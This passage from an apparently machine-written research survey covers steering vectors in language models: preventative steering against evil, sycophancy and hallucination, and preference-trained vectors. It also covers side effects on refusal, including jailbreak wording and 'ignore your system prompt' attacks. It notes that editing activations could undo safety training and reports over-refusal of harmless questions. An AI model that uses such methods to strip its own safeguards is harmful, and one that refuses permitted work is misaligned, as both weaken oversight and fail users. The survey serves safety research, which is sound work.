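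In the most direct comparison, Chen and Arditi (2025, *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 different questions and answers. Training a model on true facts that are new to it is much like training it on made-up ones, so this might teach it to make things up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more.

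Subtraction and preventative steering could both bring hallucination back to its original level. Subtraction required a strength of 2, and accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering required a strength of 1.25, and accuracy was 79%. Only subtraction damaged MMLU scores.

### Why adding a trait can leave less of it

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine. The vector added during training already supplies the personality shift that would help the model fit the data, so training builds less of that shift into the weights. Removing the vector afterward removes the shift it supplied.

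For example, suppose a single number measures how far the activations lie along the evil direction. The original model is at 1, and a model at 5 would predict the training data best.

| Amount added during training | Total when training starts | Change made by training | Model's level after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | −2 | −1 |

If the program adds 4, the total is already right and training has nothing to correct. If it adds 6, the total is too high, so training pushes the model's own level below where it began. The final level is always 5 minus the amount added. Preventative steering is therefore a form of subtraction that training carries out and stores in the weights.

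Subtracting 4 from an ordinarily trained model would give the same final level of 1. The side effects probably differ because subtracting after training makes the later layers work with a shift that was absent during training, whereas preventative steering lets the rest of the network adjust while it learns the data.

The vaccine explanation corresponds to the row where the program adds 4. Grant and colleagues tested it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on heavily evil data while adding the vector at one layer. If the vector supplies what the data require, it should make the data easier to predict. It did so only up to a strength of about 1, with the best predictions at 0.75. At a strength of 1, the trained model still scored 63.3 for evil, compared with 91.7 without the vector. At higher strengths, the vector made the data harder to predict, but the evil score fell further, to 33.3 at a strength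 of 2 and 2.8 at 9. Most of the protection therefore came from adding more than the data required, as in the last row of the table.

Measurements of the model's activations are consistent with these results. At the start of training, the training signal pushed activations further along the evil direction without the vector, but pushed them back when the vector was applied at a strength of 2. By the end, the model trained with the vector had activations of its own that were 7.0 lower along this direction than the original model's, while ordinary training had raised them by 5.7.

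Grant and colleagues also altered the training signal without adding a vector. When they forced its component along the evil direction to always push away from evil, the model scored 0.5 after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 normally. When they only deleted that component, the model still scored 89.6. Removing the pressure along this one direction is evidently not enough, perhaps because the weights can produce evil answers in other ways. Deleting the component during preventative steering weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so part of the effect remains unexplained.

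The content of the vector matters too. A random vector of the same size left 98% of the evil score in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. An evil vector did protect against sycophancy, though, lowering the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2 at a strength of 5.

The example also predicts that preventative steering should work on a model that already has the trait. A model that starts at 5 and receives another 4 is at 9, and training brings its own level down to 1. Grant and colleagues took a model that they had already made evil and trained it further on the same evil data. With preventative steering, it ended 61.0 points lower than without. They compared this with inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to be evil in the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards. With instructions drawn at random from a set of three, this protected a fresh model about equally well but lowered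 the already evil model's score by only 0.7 points. (A single fixed instruction did somewhat better.)

### Where preventative steering falls short

Hallucination is harder to prevent than the other two main traits. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, a vector applied at one layer with a strength of 1.5 reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 56.2, but hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi had removed the whole increase in hallucination, but they steered at every layer and trained on true facts rather than deliberate fabrications.

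The model may also fail to learn something harmless from the training data. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil training answers in capital letters. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 50.8% after training with the evil vector at a strength of 2. MMLU can't detect this kind of failure because it tests what the model already knew.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on models trained to write insecure code or give bad legal, medical or security advice. After ordinary training, between 4% and 26% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding an evil vector during training kept the rate below 2% in all four cases, an average reduction of 96.6%. In three of the four, the model also learned less of the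 behaviour it was being trained on. Performance on harmless tasks did not fall, and accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% with ordinary training to 48.8% with the vector.

Those experiments all used supervised training, in which the data provide the answers. The method failed in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones. A smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on grade-school maths when trained without the vector. When trained with the evil vector, it ended at 66.0% at a strength of 1 and 38.3% at a strength of 5. One possible reason is that the model writes its practice answers with the vector on, so what it learns may not carry over when the vector is removed. This is a serious limitation because much of current training is reinforcement learning, although the test covered only one small model and one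 task.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer the simpler remedy of mixing in ordinary good examples amounting to 5% of the data. They pick examples that a misaligned model predicts much less well than an aligned model does, and leave out refusals. This reduced misalignment by 94.3%, and it produced more incoherent answers than the evil vector did but fewer than ordinary training. A version with randomly chosen examples did not hinder reinforcement learning.

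### An audit of refusals

The main argument for preventative steering was that it had little effect on general ability. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. The table gives the compliance rates, in percent, at strengths of 0 and 3.

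| Model | Hallucination, HarmBench | Sycophancy, HarmBench | Sycophancy, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 8.5 → about 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 20 → 14 | rose slightly |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 48 → 48 | 42 → 59 |

The hallucination vector made all three models much safer on HarmBench, with the same trend on StrongREJECT. It reduced hallucination far less, and hallucination scores were still at least 70 out of 100 at full strength. Most of the safety improvement came by a strength of 1.25, when hallucination scores were still above 96. Safety improved less on XSTest, where the two Qwen models' compliance with unsafe requests levelled off at roughly 25% to 43%.

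Training on the hallucination data itself seems to have weakened refusal. At strength 0, Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after this training, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may mostly have prevented this damage. A model that hallucinates or complies with a harmful request is answering when it should have declined, so the two behaviors may share part of a direction, but the audit didn't test this.

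For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the benchmarks gave conflicting results. On the larger Qwen model, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance on XSTest rose by 17 points. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the vector made the model safer, less safe or neither. The usual checks would not have detected these changes, because MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths and the answers stayed coherent.

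Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and report no margins of error, so the smaller shifts could be chance. They measured refusal only for preventative steering, so we don't know whether subtraction would have done better or worse. They also subtracted the vector from the original models rather than the fine-tuned ones, so their figures for the trait don't show which method removes it better. The drops in hallucination are less likely to be chance, because they were large and were repeated on three models.

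*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) suggests why a personality vector might affect refusal. Earlier layers compute the refusal, and late layers then control whether it reaches the output, depending on the persona the model has adopted. A vector that changes the persona could therefore change refusals without acting on the part of the network that recognizes a harmful request.

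### Vectors taken from the default assistant

The usual pipeline extracts the vector from the model in its role as a helpful assistant. Even the evil examples come from a prompt such as "You are an evil assistant", and in many versions the away prompt describes a helpful one. But users ask chatbots to play other characters, and a model's persona can shift gradually over a long conversation.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) repeats the extraction with the model prompted to adopt another persona. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, is then noticeably different. These differences are consistent across traits and personas and go along with differences in how well the vectors steer the model and how well probes (simple classifiers that read the model's activations) detect the trait.

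Suppose that a trait's direction under some persona has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its direction in the default assistant. Subtracting a default vector of length 4 then moves the activation back by only 2 along the persona's direction for the trait, while also moving it about 3.5 in a direction unrelated to the trait. Raising the strength to 8 would remove the intended 4, but it would double the unrelated shift to about 7. A monitor that uses the default vector may likewise register only half of a change in the trait. The cosine here is invented, and the true loss will depend on the persona.

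A preference vector found under one persona can also steer a model's choices under others. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between pairs of tasks. Using only the default assistant, they found a direction in its activations that predicts its choice. They then gave Gemma-3-27B six other personas, added this vector to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other. Averaged over the personas, the chance of picking the first task rose from about 5% to 95% between the two extremes of steering strength.

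The direction carried over, but its effect depended on the persona. Adding the preference vector made the model more evil when it answered open-ended questions as an evil character, but had no measurable effect on evil in the default assistant. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector represents what the current persona favours, which for an evil character includes harm. A developer who tested the vector only on the default assistant would not have seen the increase in evil.

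Some personas probably lie further from the assistant than others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) subtracts a model's average activation over many played roles from its activation as the default assistant. In three models, the resulting direction was close to the main direction along which the roles differ. Traits such as "grounded" and "transparent" lie toward the assistant's end, while "subversive" and "dramatic" lie toward the other. Vectors for traits at the far end may be the least reliable, because a model that shows those traits strongly has moved away from the persona the vectors were computed from.

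A developer can extract the vector again under each persona that users are likely to request, and test it under each. Averaging these vectors might help, as averaging over several away words did for Wang and colleagues, but nobody has yet shown that it works for personas. Preventative steering also needs testing under different system prompts. Grant and colleagues found that most of the evil left after preventative steering disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. A test with the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait that would return under the training prompt.

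## Steering vectors learned from preference pairs

An averaged steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of texts. Averaging doesn't test whether adding the vector changes what the model writes, and *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that vectors made this way may not match the intended behaviour. Its method instead trains the vector on chosen and rejected responses, as DPO trains a whole model. Training changes only the vector, and the model's weights stay fixed.

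Suppose the averaged difference is (2, 2), but only the first number affects which response the model writes, while the second reflects an irrelevant difference in wording. Training that starts from (0, 0) would leave the second number at 0, because changing it doesn't improve the loss, and might arrive at (3, 0).

### One vector for both directions

Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) learns a steering vector from pairs of responses, where the chosen response shows the target behaviour and the rejected one shows its opposite. It scores each response as in DPO, with the unsteered model as the reference. Some training steps add the vector to the activations and use the ordinary DPO loss. Others subtract the vector and swap the two responses in the loss. This trains a single vector to favour the chosen response when added and the rejected one when subtracted.

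Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that BiPO did badly at inserting arbitrary concepts into answers. They suspect the reference model is the cause, because BiPO only measures how far steering has moved the model from where it started, and an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is extremely unlikely to begin with.

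The arithmetic of the loss makes this plausible. Suppose the bridge answer starts out e^100 times less likely than an ordinary one, which is possible for long responses, and β is 0.1. Once steering has improved that ratio by a factor of e^50, the two scores differ by 5. The factor that scales each training step has then shrunk to 0.7%, so training has almost stopped, but the bridge answer is still e^50 times less likely than the ordinary one.

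### Dropping the reference model

Wu and colleagues propose reference-free preference steering (RePS). When the program adds the vector, RePS compares the two responses' log-probabilities per token under steering:

gap = weight × (chosen log-probability ÷ chosen length) − (rejected log-probability ÷ rejected length)

The loss is −log σ(gap). The weight is the unsteered model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one, with a minimum of 1. The weight would be 100 for the bridge answer, so training puts the most weight on chosen responses that the unsteered model is least likely to produce relative to the rejected ones.

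RePS also drops BiPO's symmetry. To steer away from a concept, it removes the activation's component along the vector and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response. It removes this component only if it is positive, so an activation that contains none of the concept is left unchanged. When RePS adds the vector during training, it varies the strength at random.

The main test used sets of 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", with 72 training pairs per concept. The two largest models were tested on 100 concepts. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The table shows their harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. "Imitation" means training the vector only to make responses with the concept more likely, without using rejected responses.

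| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Averaged vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Imitation vector | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| RePS with LoRA | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

Most of the improvement over the averaged vector comes from training the vector, even by imitation alone. Imitation more than doubles the score on the two smaller models, and contrasting with a rejected response adds another 0.09 to 0.10. On the two larger models, the contrast adds at most 0.04. A prompt still scores higher than every vector on every model except the smallest.

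LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, is more flexible than a vector but did worse on the three larger models. Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search for good settings might change this.

### Suppressing a concept

To suppress a concept, Wu and colleagues subtracted the trained vector. They rewrote the user requests to call for the concept and gave points for leaving it out. In a second test, the concepts were 20 rules like those in system prompts, and the user explicitly told the model to ignore its system prompt. Scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable because the concepts differ.

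| Method | Ordinary test, 12B | Ordinary test, 27B | Under attack, 12B | Under attack, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's request | 1.297 | 1.258 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the user's request | – | – | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Imitation vector, subtracted | 0.912 | 0.940 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| RePS vector, subtracted | 1.035 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting did best in the ordinary test. RePS beat imitation on these two larger models but did slightly worse than imitation on the smaller ones.

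The vectors withstood attacks much better than the prompts did. The prompts did worse on the 27B model than on the 12B one, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to ignore earlier instructions. A vector isn't part of the text, so the user can't cancel it with an instruction. Another attack filled the prompt with examples of the rule being broken. Against this attack, the RePS vector did about as well as a prompt placed after the request, and much better than one placed before it. But both attacks target prompts, and an attack designed for vectors might work better against them.

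### Whether DPO itself learns a steering vector

BiPO uses the DPO loss to train a vector. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary DPO has much the same effect, even though it can change weights throughout the network. On this view, DPO pushes activations along one direction that produces approved answers and leaves the model's concepts and knowledge largely unchanged.

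Their derivation uses the token unembeddings with which Razin and colleagues explained how preferring "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits:

log(chosen probability ÷ rejected probability) = final activation · (chosen unembedding − rejected unembedding)

The loss falls fastest when the final activation moves along the vector in brackets, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

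Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public preference data sets. For each of a set of new prompts, they recorded a final-layer activation before and after training and calculated the shift. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. A decomposition of all the shifts also found one dominant direction, with the second-largest less than a tenth its size.

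Adding a preference vector to the original model's activations improved its ratings and reduced toxicity up to a moderate strength. Beyond that, its answers drifted away from the question. Subtracting the vector from the DPO-trained model's activations at a strength of about 1 nearly restored the original behaviour.

The last result may be weaker evidence than it seems. If every prompt's final activation shifted by nearly the same amount in the same direction, subtracting the average shift must nearly restore the original output. The result would be independent evidence if the vector came from the unembeddings instead, but the paper defines the vector as the average shift in one place and as a difference of unembeddings in another.

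There is also no comparison with other kinds of training. Llama 2 7B was first trained to continue text, and any training on conversations might shift all its activations toward replying like an assistant.

### One pair of tokens or many

The derivation is correct for one pair of tokens after one prompt. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that it doesn't imply a direction shared across examples. One pair of responses may first differ at "Yes" and "No", and another at "Paris" and "Rome", and the two differences in unembeddings may have nothing in common. Even within one pair, the formula holds exactly only at the first token where the responses differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts and has a different activation for each. Experiments therefore have to establish whether there is a shared direction.

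Their experiments suggest that it depends on the concept. They used DPO to train small changes to the model's attention layers. These changes affect activations differently depending on the text. For 150 concepts and six models, they compared the average shift in activations with an ordinary averaged steering vector. The two agreed best for concepts that change the whole output, such as its language or format, and less well for concepts such as how to frame an argument. They note that low agreement doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

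A more direct test asks how much of the preference loss a fixed vector can remove. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, compared fixed vectors with an adapter, a small trained network that reads the activation at one layer and decides which features of a sparse autoencoder to strengthen or weaken at each token. They used the UltraFeedback preference data and a variant of the DPO loss that has no reference model. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

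| Method | Preference loss | Grade-school maths | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.99 | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| Best fixed vector | 5.39 | – | – |
| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Training all the weights | 2.19 | 4.4% | – |

The fixed vector achieved a third of the reduction from training all the weights, and the adapter achieved 92% of it. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that no fixed vector, including one trained with BiPO, can capture general preferences, but they tested only averaged vectors. Training more than doubled vectors' scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so a trained vector might close part of this gap.

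The adapter also made the model worse despite its low loss. The model's answers lost the spaces between words, and on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, maths accuracy fell from 75.7% to zero. The comparison shows how well each method can fit preference data, not how well the resulting model answers.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Raina and colleagues. A shift with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the average has 12% of its squared length in other directions. The part along the average could account for most of the movement, while the remainder, which varies with the prompt, could account for much of the improvement in loss. Nobody has measured both in the same model.

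### What a low-rank change shows

A change is low-rank if it moves activations along only a few independent directions. We can't infer much about what the model has learned from the rank alone. Suppose training moves activations by +2 along a refusal direction for every dangerous request and by −2 for every harmless one. All the movement is along one line, so the change has rank one, but the model has learned to treat the two kinds of request differently. A fixed vector couldn't reproduce this because it shifts activations equally for every request, and the average shift is zero if the two kinds are equally common.

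A steering vector's direction also doesn't show how it works. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that refusal vectors from averaging, imitation and preference training pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but acted through largely the same connections in the network.

Being easy to reverse isn't in itself evidence of shallow learning, since subtracting the weight changes made by any fine-tuning restores the original model, even if the fine-tuning taught it new facts. Raina and colleagues also didn't measure beliefs. They could have tested, for instance, whether a model trained to be honest stays honest in kinds of situations its training data didn't cover. Their results do raise a security concern, since anyone who can edit such a model's activations might undo its training with one subtraction.

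Ferrao and colleagues had a language model label the features their adapter could use, then switched off one category at a time. Switching off the style and formatting features raised the 2-billion-parameter model's loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off the features for honesty, ethics and safety raised it only to 2.63. The difference was smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model, whose loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style features and to 2.67 without the honesty, ethics and safety features. When they retrained the smaller model's adapter without style features, the model's score on a test of truthfulness rose from 56.1 to 60.1, but its loss was higher.

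This supports part of what Raina and colleagues suspect, because the adapter reduced the loss mainly by changing how answers look. But the labels agreed only moderately with human labels, and an adapter that produces such poor text may not have learned what ordinary preference training teaches.

### Preference vectors in the weights

The same contrast can be computed from weights. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train one copy of a model with DPO to be helpful and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that it learns to be unhelpful. They do the same for harmlessness, then combine the weights:

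new weights = base + strength × (helpful − unhelpful) + strength × (harmless − harmful)

The resulting model runs as fast as any other, and a developer can change either strength in seconds without retraining. People who ranked answers from four methods preferred this method's answers in 77.5% of pairwise comparisons for helpfulness and 52.2% for harmlessness. Two methods based on reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, at 55.0% and 58.6%, but refused about twice as many harmless questions.

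Training on swapped labels produces a change that is only partly the opposite of the original change. The first training step is exactly opposite, because swapping the labels reverses the DPO gradient. By the end of training, the cosine similarity between the two changes was between −0.47 and −0.71, depending on the model and the preference, where −1 would mean exact opposites. If the two changes are equally long, the part they share makes up between 14% and 27% of each one's squared length, and subtracting one change from the other cancels it. Some of the shared part may be likelihood displacement, since both runs can make both responses less likely, but nobody has tested this.

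Using both halves worked better than adding the helpful and harmless changes alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, an automatic helpfulness score rose from 1.45 to 2.00 and a harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. Part of this gain may come from greater steering strength, because Liang and colleagues compared the two versions without adjusting for length. With cosines near −0.7, the difference between two equally long changes is about 1.8 times as long as either one.

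Vectors for different preferences also interfere with one another. On Llama 3.2 3B, adding a vector for supportive counselling to the first two lowered the honesty score from −1.17 to −1.86, below the base model's −1.58. Adding an honesty vector instead raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 2.27.

The method depends on DPO more than the formula suggests. With DPO, three training runs with different random seeds gave almost identical preference vectors. With reinforcement learning, the helpful and unhelpful changes were each similar across runs (cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.87), but the difference between them varied much more (0.26). The two changes probably shared much of what was reproducible, so subtracting one from the other left mostly noise. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness with the reinforcement learning vectors, but it refused 70% of harmless questions,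 compared with 10% for the DPO version.

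## What steering vectors change besides their target

The audit of preventative steering found changes in refusal that the usual checks would have missed. Several 2026 experiments tested more widely for such effects, using vectors that a program adds or subtracts while the model writes.

### A table of effects across 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects many others. The 67 behaviours cover ordinary assistant work, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy, keeping code changes small and refusing borderline requests. The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

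For each behaviour, they averaged the differences over about 50 pairs of prompts and applied the resulting vector at one layer near the middle of the network. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed their own behaviour. Ong and colleagues steered with only these, but still measured the effects on the remaining behaviours. Each entry in their table took four steps:

1. They found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, over which the text stayed coherent.
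2. The model answered 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths in that range. The prompts included ambiguous requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear.
3. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as strength increased. The average slope, multiplied by the width of the range, gave the total change in score from the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition.

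This required about 128,000 steered answers per model. Fitting a single line assumes that subtracting a vector has the opposite effect of adding it, which was roughly true at these moderate strengths. A statistical test rejected the straight line in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was usually small.

### Separating effects from noise

The table has more than 3,000 entries per model, so an ordinary test with a 5% error rate would flag over 150 even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues compared each average slope with its variation across the 96 prompts, then applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged entries below 5%. Their design could typically detect changes of about 0.1 points. In a small control test, random vectors at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007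 points. The effects ranked similarly in tables built from two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

Scores from a second judge, from another model family, correlated closely with the first judge's (0.93), but agreement with people is much less certain. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The judge met the agreement standard the researchers had set in advance on only four of the 15. The effects are therefore real changes in the text, but a person might describe them differently than the judge does.

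### Which behaviours change together

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed an effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In the smaller Gemma model, the largest effect came from a vector for explaining policies, which increased initiative (making suggestions the user hadn't asked for) by 1.09 points. The initiative vector in the same model affected 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent affected nine.

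A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each table. Vectors that increase initiative also tend to produce more examples and background explanation, and fewer short answers. The pattern remained when Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicts in unsteered text, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect how the judge scores longer answers.

This pattern accounts for roughly 40% of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. About half of the individual effects come mostly from outside the pattern, so a developer still can't correct for wordiness alone.

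Two behaviours can also affect each other in opposite directions. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% showed this pattern.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The direction that produces a behaviour need not be the direction along which its score rises.

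| Behaviour | Steering vector | Direction along which the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The effect of a vector on a score is the dot product of the vector and the score's direction. Adding the thoroughness vector raises both scores by 1. Adding the uncertainty vector raises the uncertainty score by 2 but changes the thoroughness score by 1 − 2 = −1. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is 0.71 in either order, so it can't correctly predict both the +1 effect on uncertainty and the −1 effect on thoroughness. In the real models, even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in effects.

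### Forecasting effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasts use the same kind of dot product. They train a probe for each behaviour to predict the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steering layer. They also fit a formula that estimates how a change at the steering layer will affect activations at that later layer. They fit both using only one or two thousand unsteered answers, so nobody has to steer the model first.

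The forecasts are somewhat informative but far from reliable. Ong and colleagues tested them on behaviours that the probes could detect well. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would reach only about 0.8 to 0.9.

For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods could be chance. The method has the advantage of covering behaviours that have no working steering vector.

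That top tenth also contained only about a fifth of the largest actual effects. A developer could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but not what to skip.

### Compliance with harmful requests

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for other traits change how often a model complies with harmful requests. They built the vectors from multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues did, and applied them to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, both as written and with two simple kinds of added wording meant to defeat safety training. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

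For plain requests, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the added wording, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally increased compliance. A vector for coordinating with other AIs and one for opposing LGBTQ rights both reduced it, so a trait's name is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

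To explain these differences, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Vectors pointing partly along this direction reduced compliance, and those pointing partly against it increased compliance. In one of the two settings with added wording, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model.

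Lower compliance isn't always an improvement. In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights lowered compliance with harmful requests but also made the models refuse many more harmless ones. A self-awareness vector increased compliance with harmful requests while reducing false refusals.

A vector's overlap with the refusal direction helps predict how much it will change compliance, but accounts for only a small part of that change. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in compliance shrank by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Refusal may depend on several directions, so that a vector opposing one of them tends to oppose the others. Later layers might also restore the part that was removed.

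Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. Across 46 to 51 vectors per model, the correlation between a vector's overlap with a refusal direction and its effect on refusal was slightly negative, between −0.22 and −0.11. If the relationship held, it would have been clearly positive. They measured how strictly a model refused borderline requests, at strengths that kept its text coherent, whereas Li and colleagues counted harmful answers, often to requests designed to defeat safety training. Neither group ran the other's test, so the disagreement could come from the models, the vectors or the measurements. For now, low overlap with a refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

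### Learning what to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, let training choose the direction to remove. The training has three aims:

- On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely to begin with refusal words as the unsteered model.
- On prompts about the intended trait, it should write much as it did with the original vector.
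- On harmless requests that look dangerous, it should refuse no more often than the unsteered model.

The first aim is the objective, and the other two are constraints whose weights rise automatically when the model violates them. Training changes only the direction and takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for the smaller models.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at a steering strength of 1, averaged over the three traits and seven conditions. The conditions were plain requests and six kinds of attack, three of which did not appear in training.

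| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors' intended effect on behaviour averaged 105% of the original in the smaller Qwen model, 88% in the larger one and 113% in Llama. Scores on general ability tests stayed close to those with the original vectors. In a test with one Llama vector, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised their rate to 13 points above the unsteered rate, and dropping both constraints raised it to 50 points above.

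The correction is less complete at higher strengths. At a strength of 1.5, the original corrigibility vector raised Llama's compliance by 47 points under one kind of attack, and the corrected vector still raised it by 12.5 points.

Even a vector for conciseness made Qwen2.5-7B less safe, raising its average compliance with harmful requests from 24.5% to 32.5%. The correction lowered compliance to 12.2% while keeping answers just as short. The original vector's effect varied widely between attacks, lowering compliance by 21 points under one and raising it by 26 under another. For plain requests, compliance rose only from 2.4% to 4.6%. Ong and colleagues' results for the same model suggest a possible reason why conciseness affects safety, since most of the squared effect on the model's safety behaviours followed the pattern of long and short answers.

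Li and Kasneci conclude that a separable part of the vector causes most of the harm, but removing that part could also reduce harm by adding a push toward refusal that the vector never contained. Suppose the first number of an activation controls conciseness and the second controls refusal. The vector (1, 0) has no effect on refusal, but removing its component along (1, −1) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which pushes toward refusal. The training rewards such extra refusal on harmful requests, which may be why compliance in the Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate.

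Because the method also restores the vector's original length, removing one freely chosen direction can produce any vector of that length less than 90 degrees from the original. Removing two, four or eight directions makes no other vectors possible. This helps explain why removing more directions from the conciseness vector gave no further safety gain. Compliance fell 12.3 points below the unsteered rate with one direction removed and 10.3 points below it with eight removed. The experiments show that a safer vector with nearly the same intended effect exists, but they don't show that the harm came from a single part of the original.

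Adding the original vectors to Llama at a strength of 1.5 raised its compliance by up to 37 points under one kind of attack, averaged over the three traits, but subtracting them also raised it by up to 24 points under another. These results are hard to explain with a single direction, because a vector that affected safety only by pointing toward or away from refusal would have opposite effects when added and subtracted. In the Qwen models, subtraction mostly lowered compliance. A developer who plans to both add and subtract a vector has to test the safety of each.

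### Language quality and relevance

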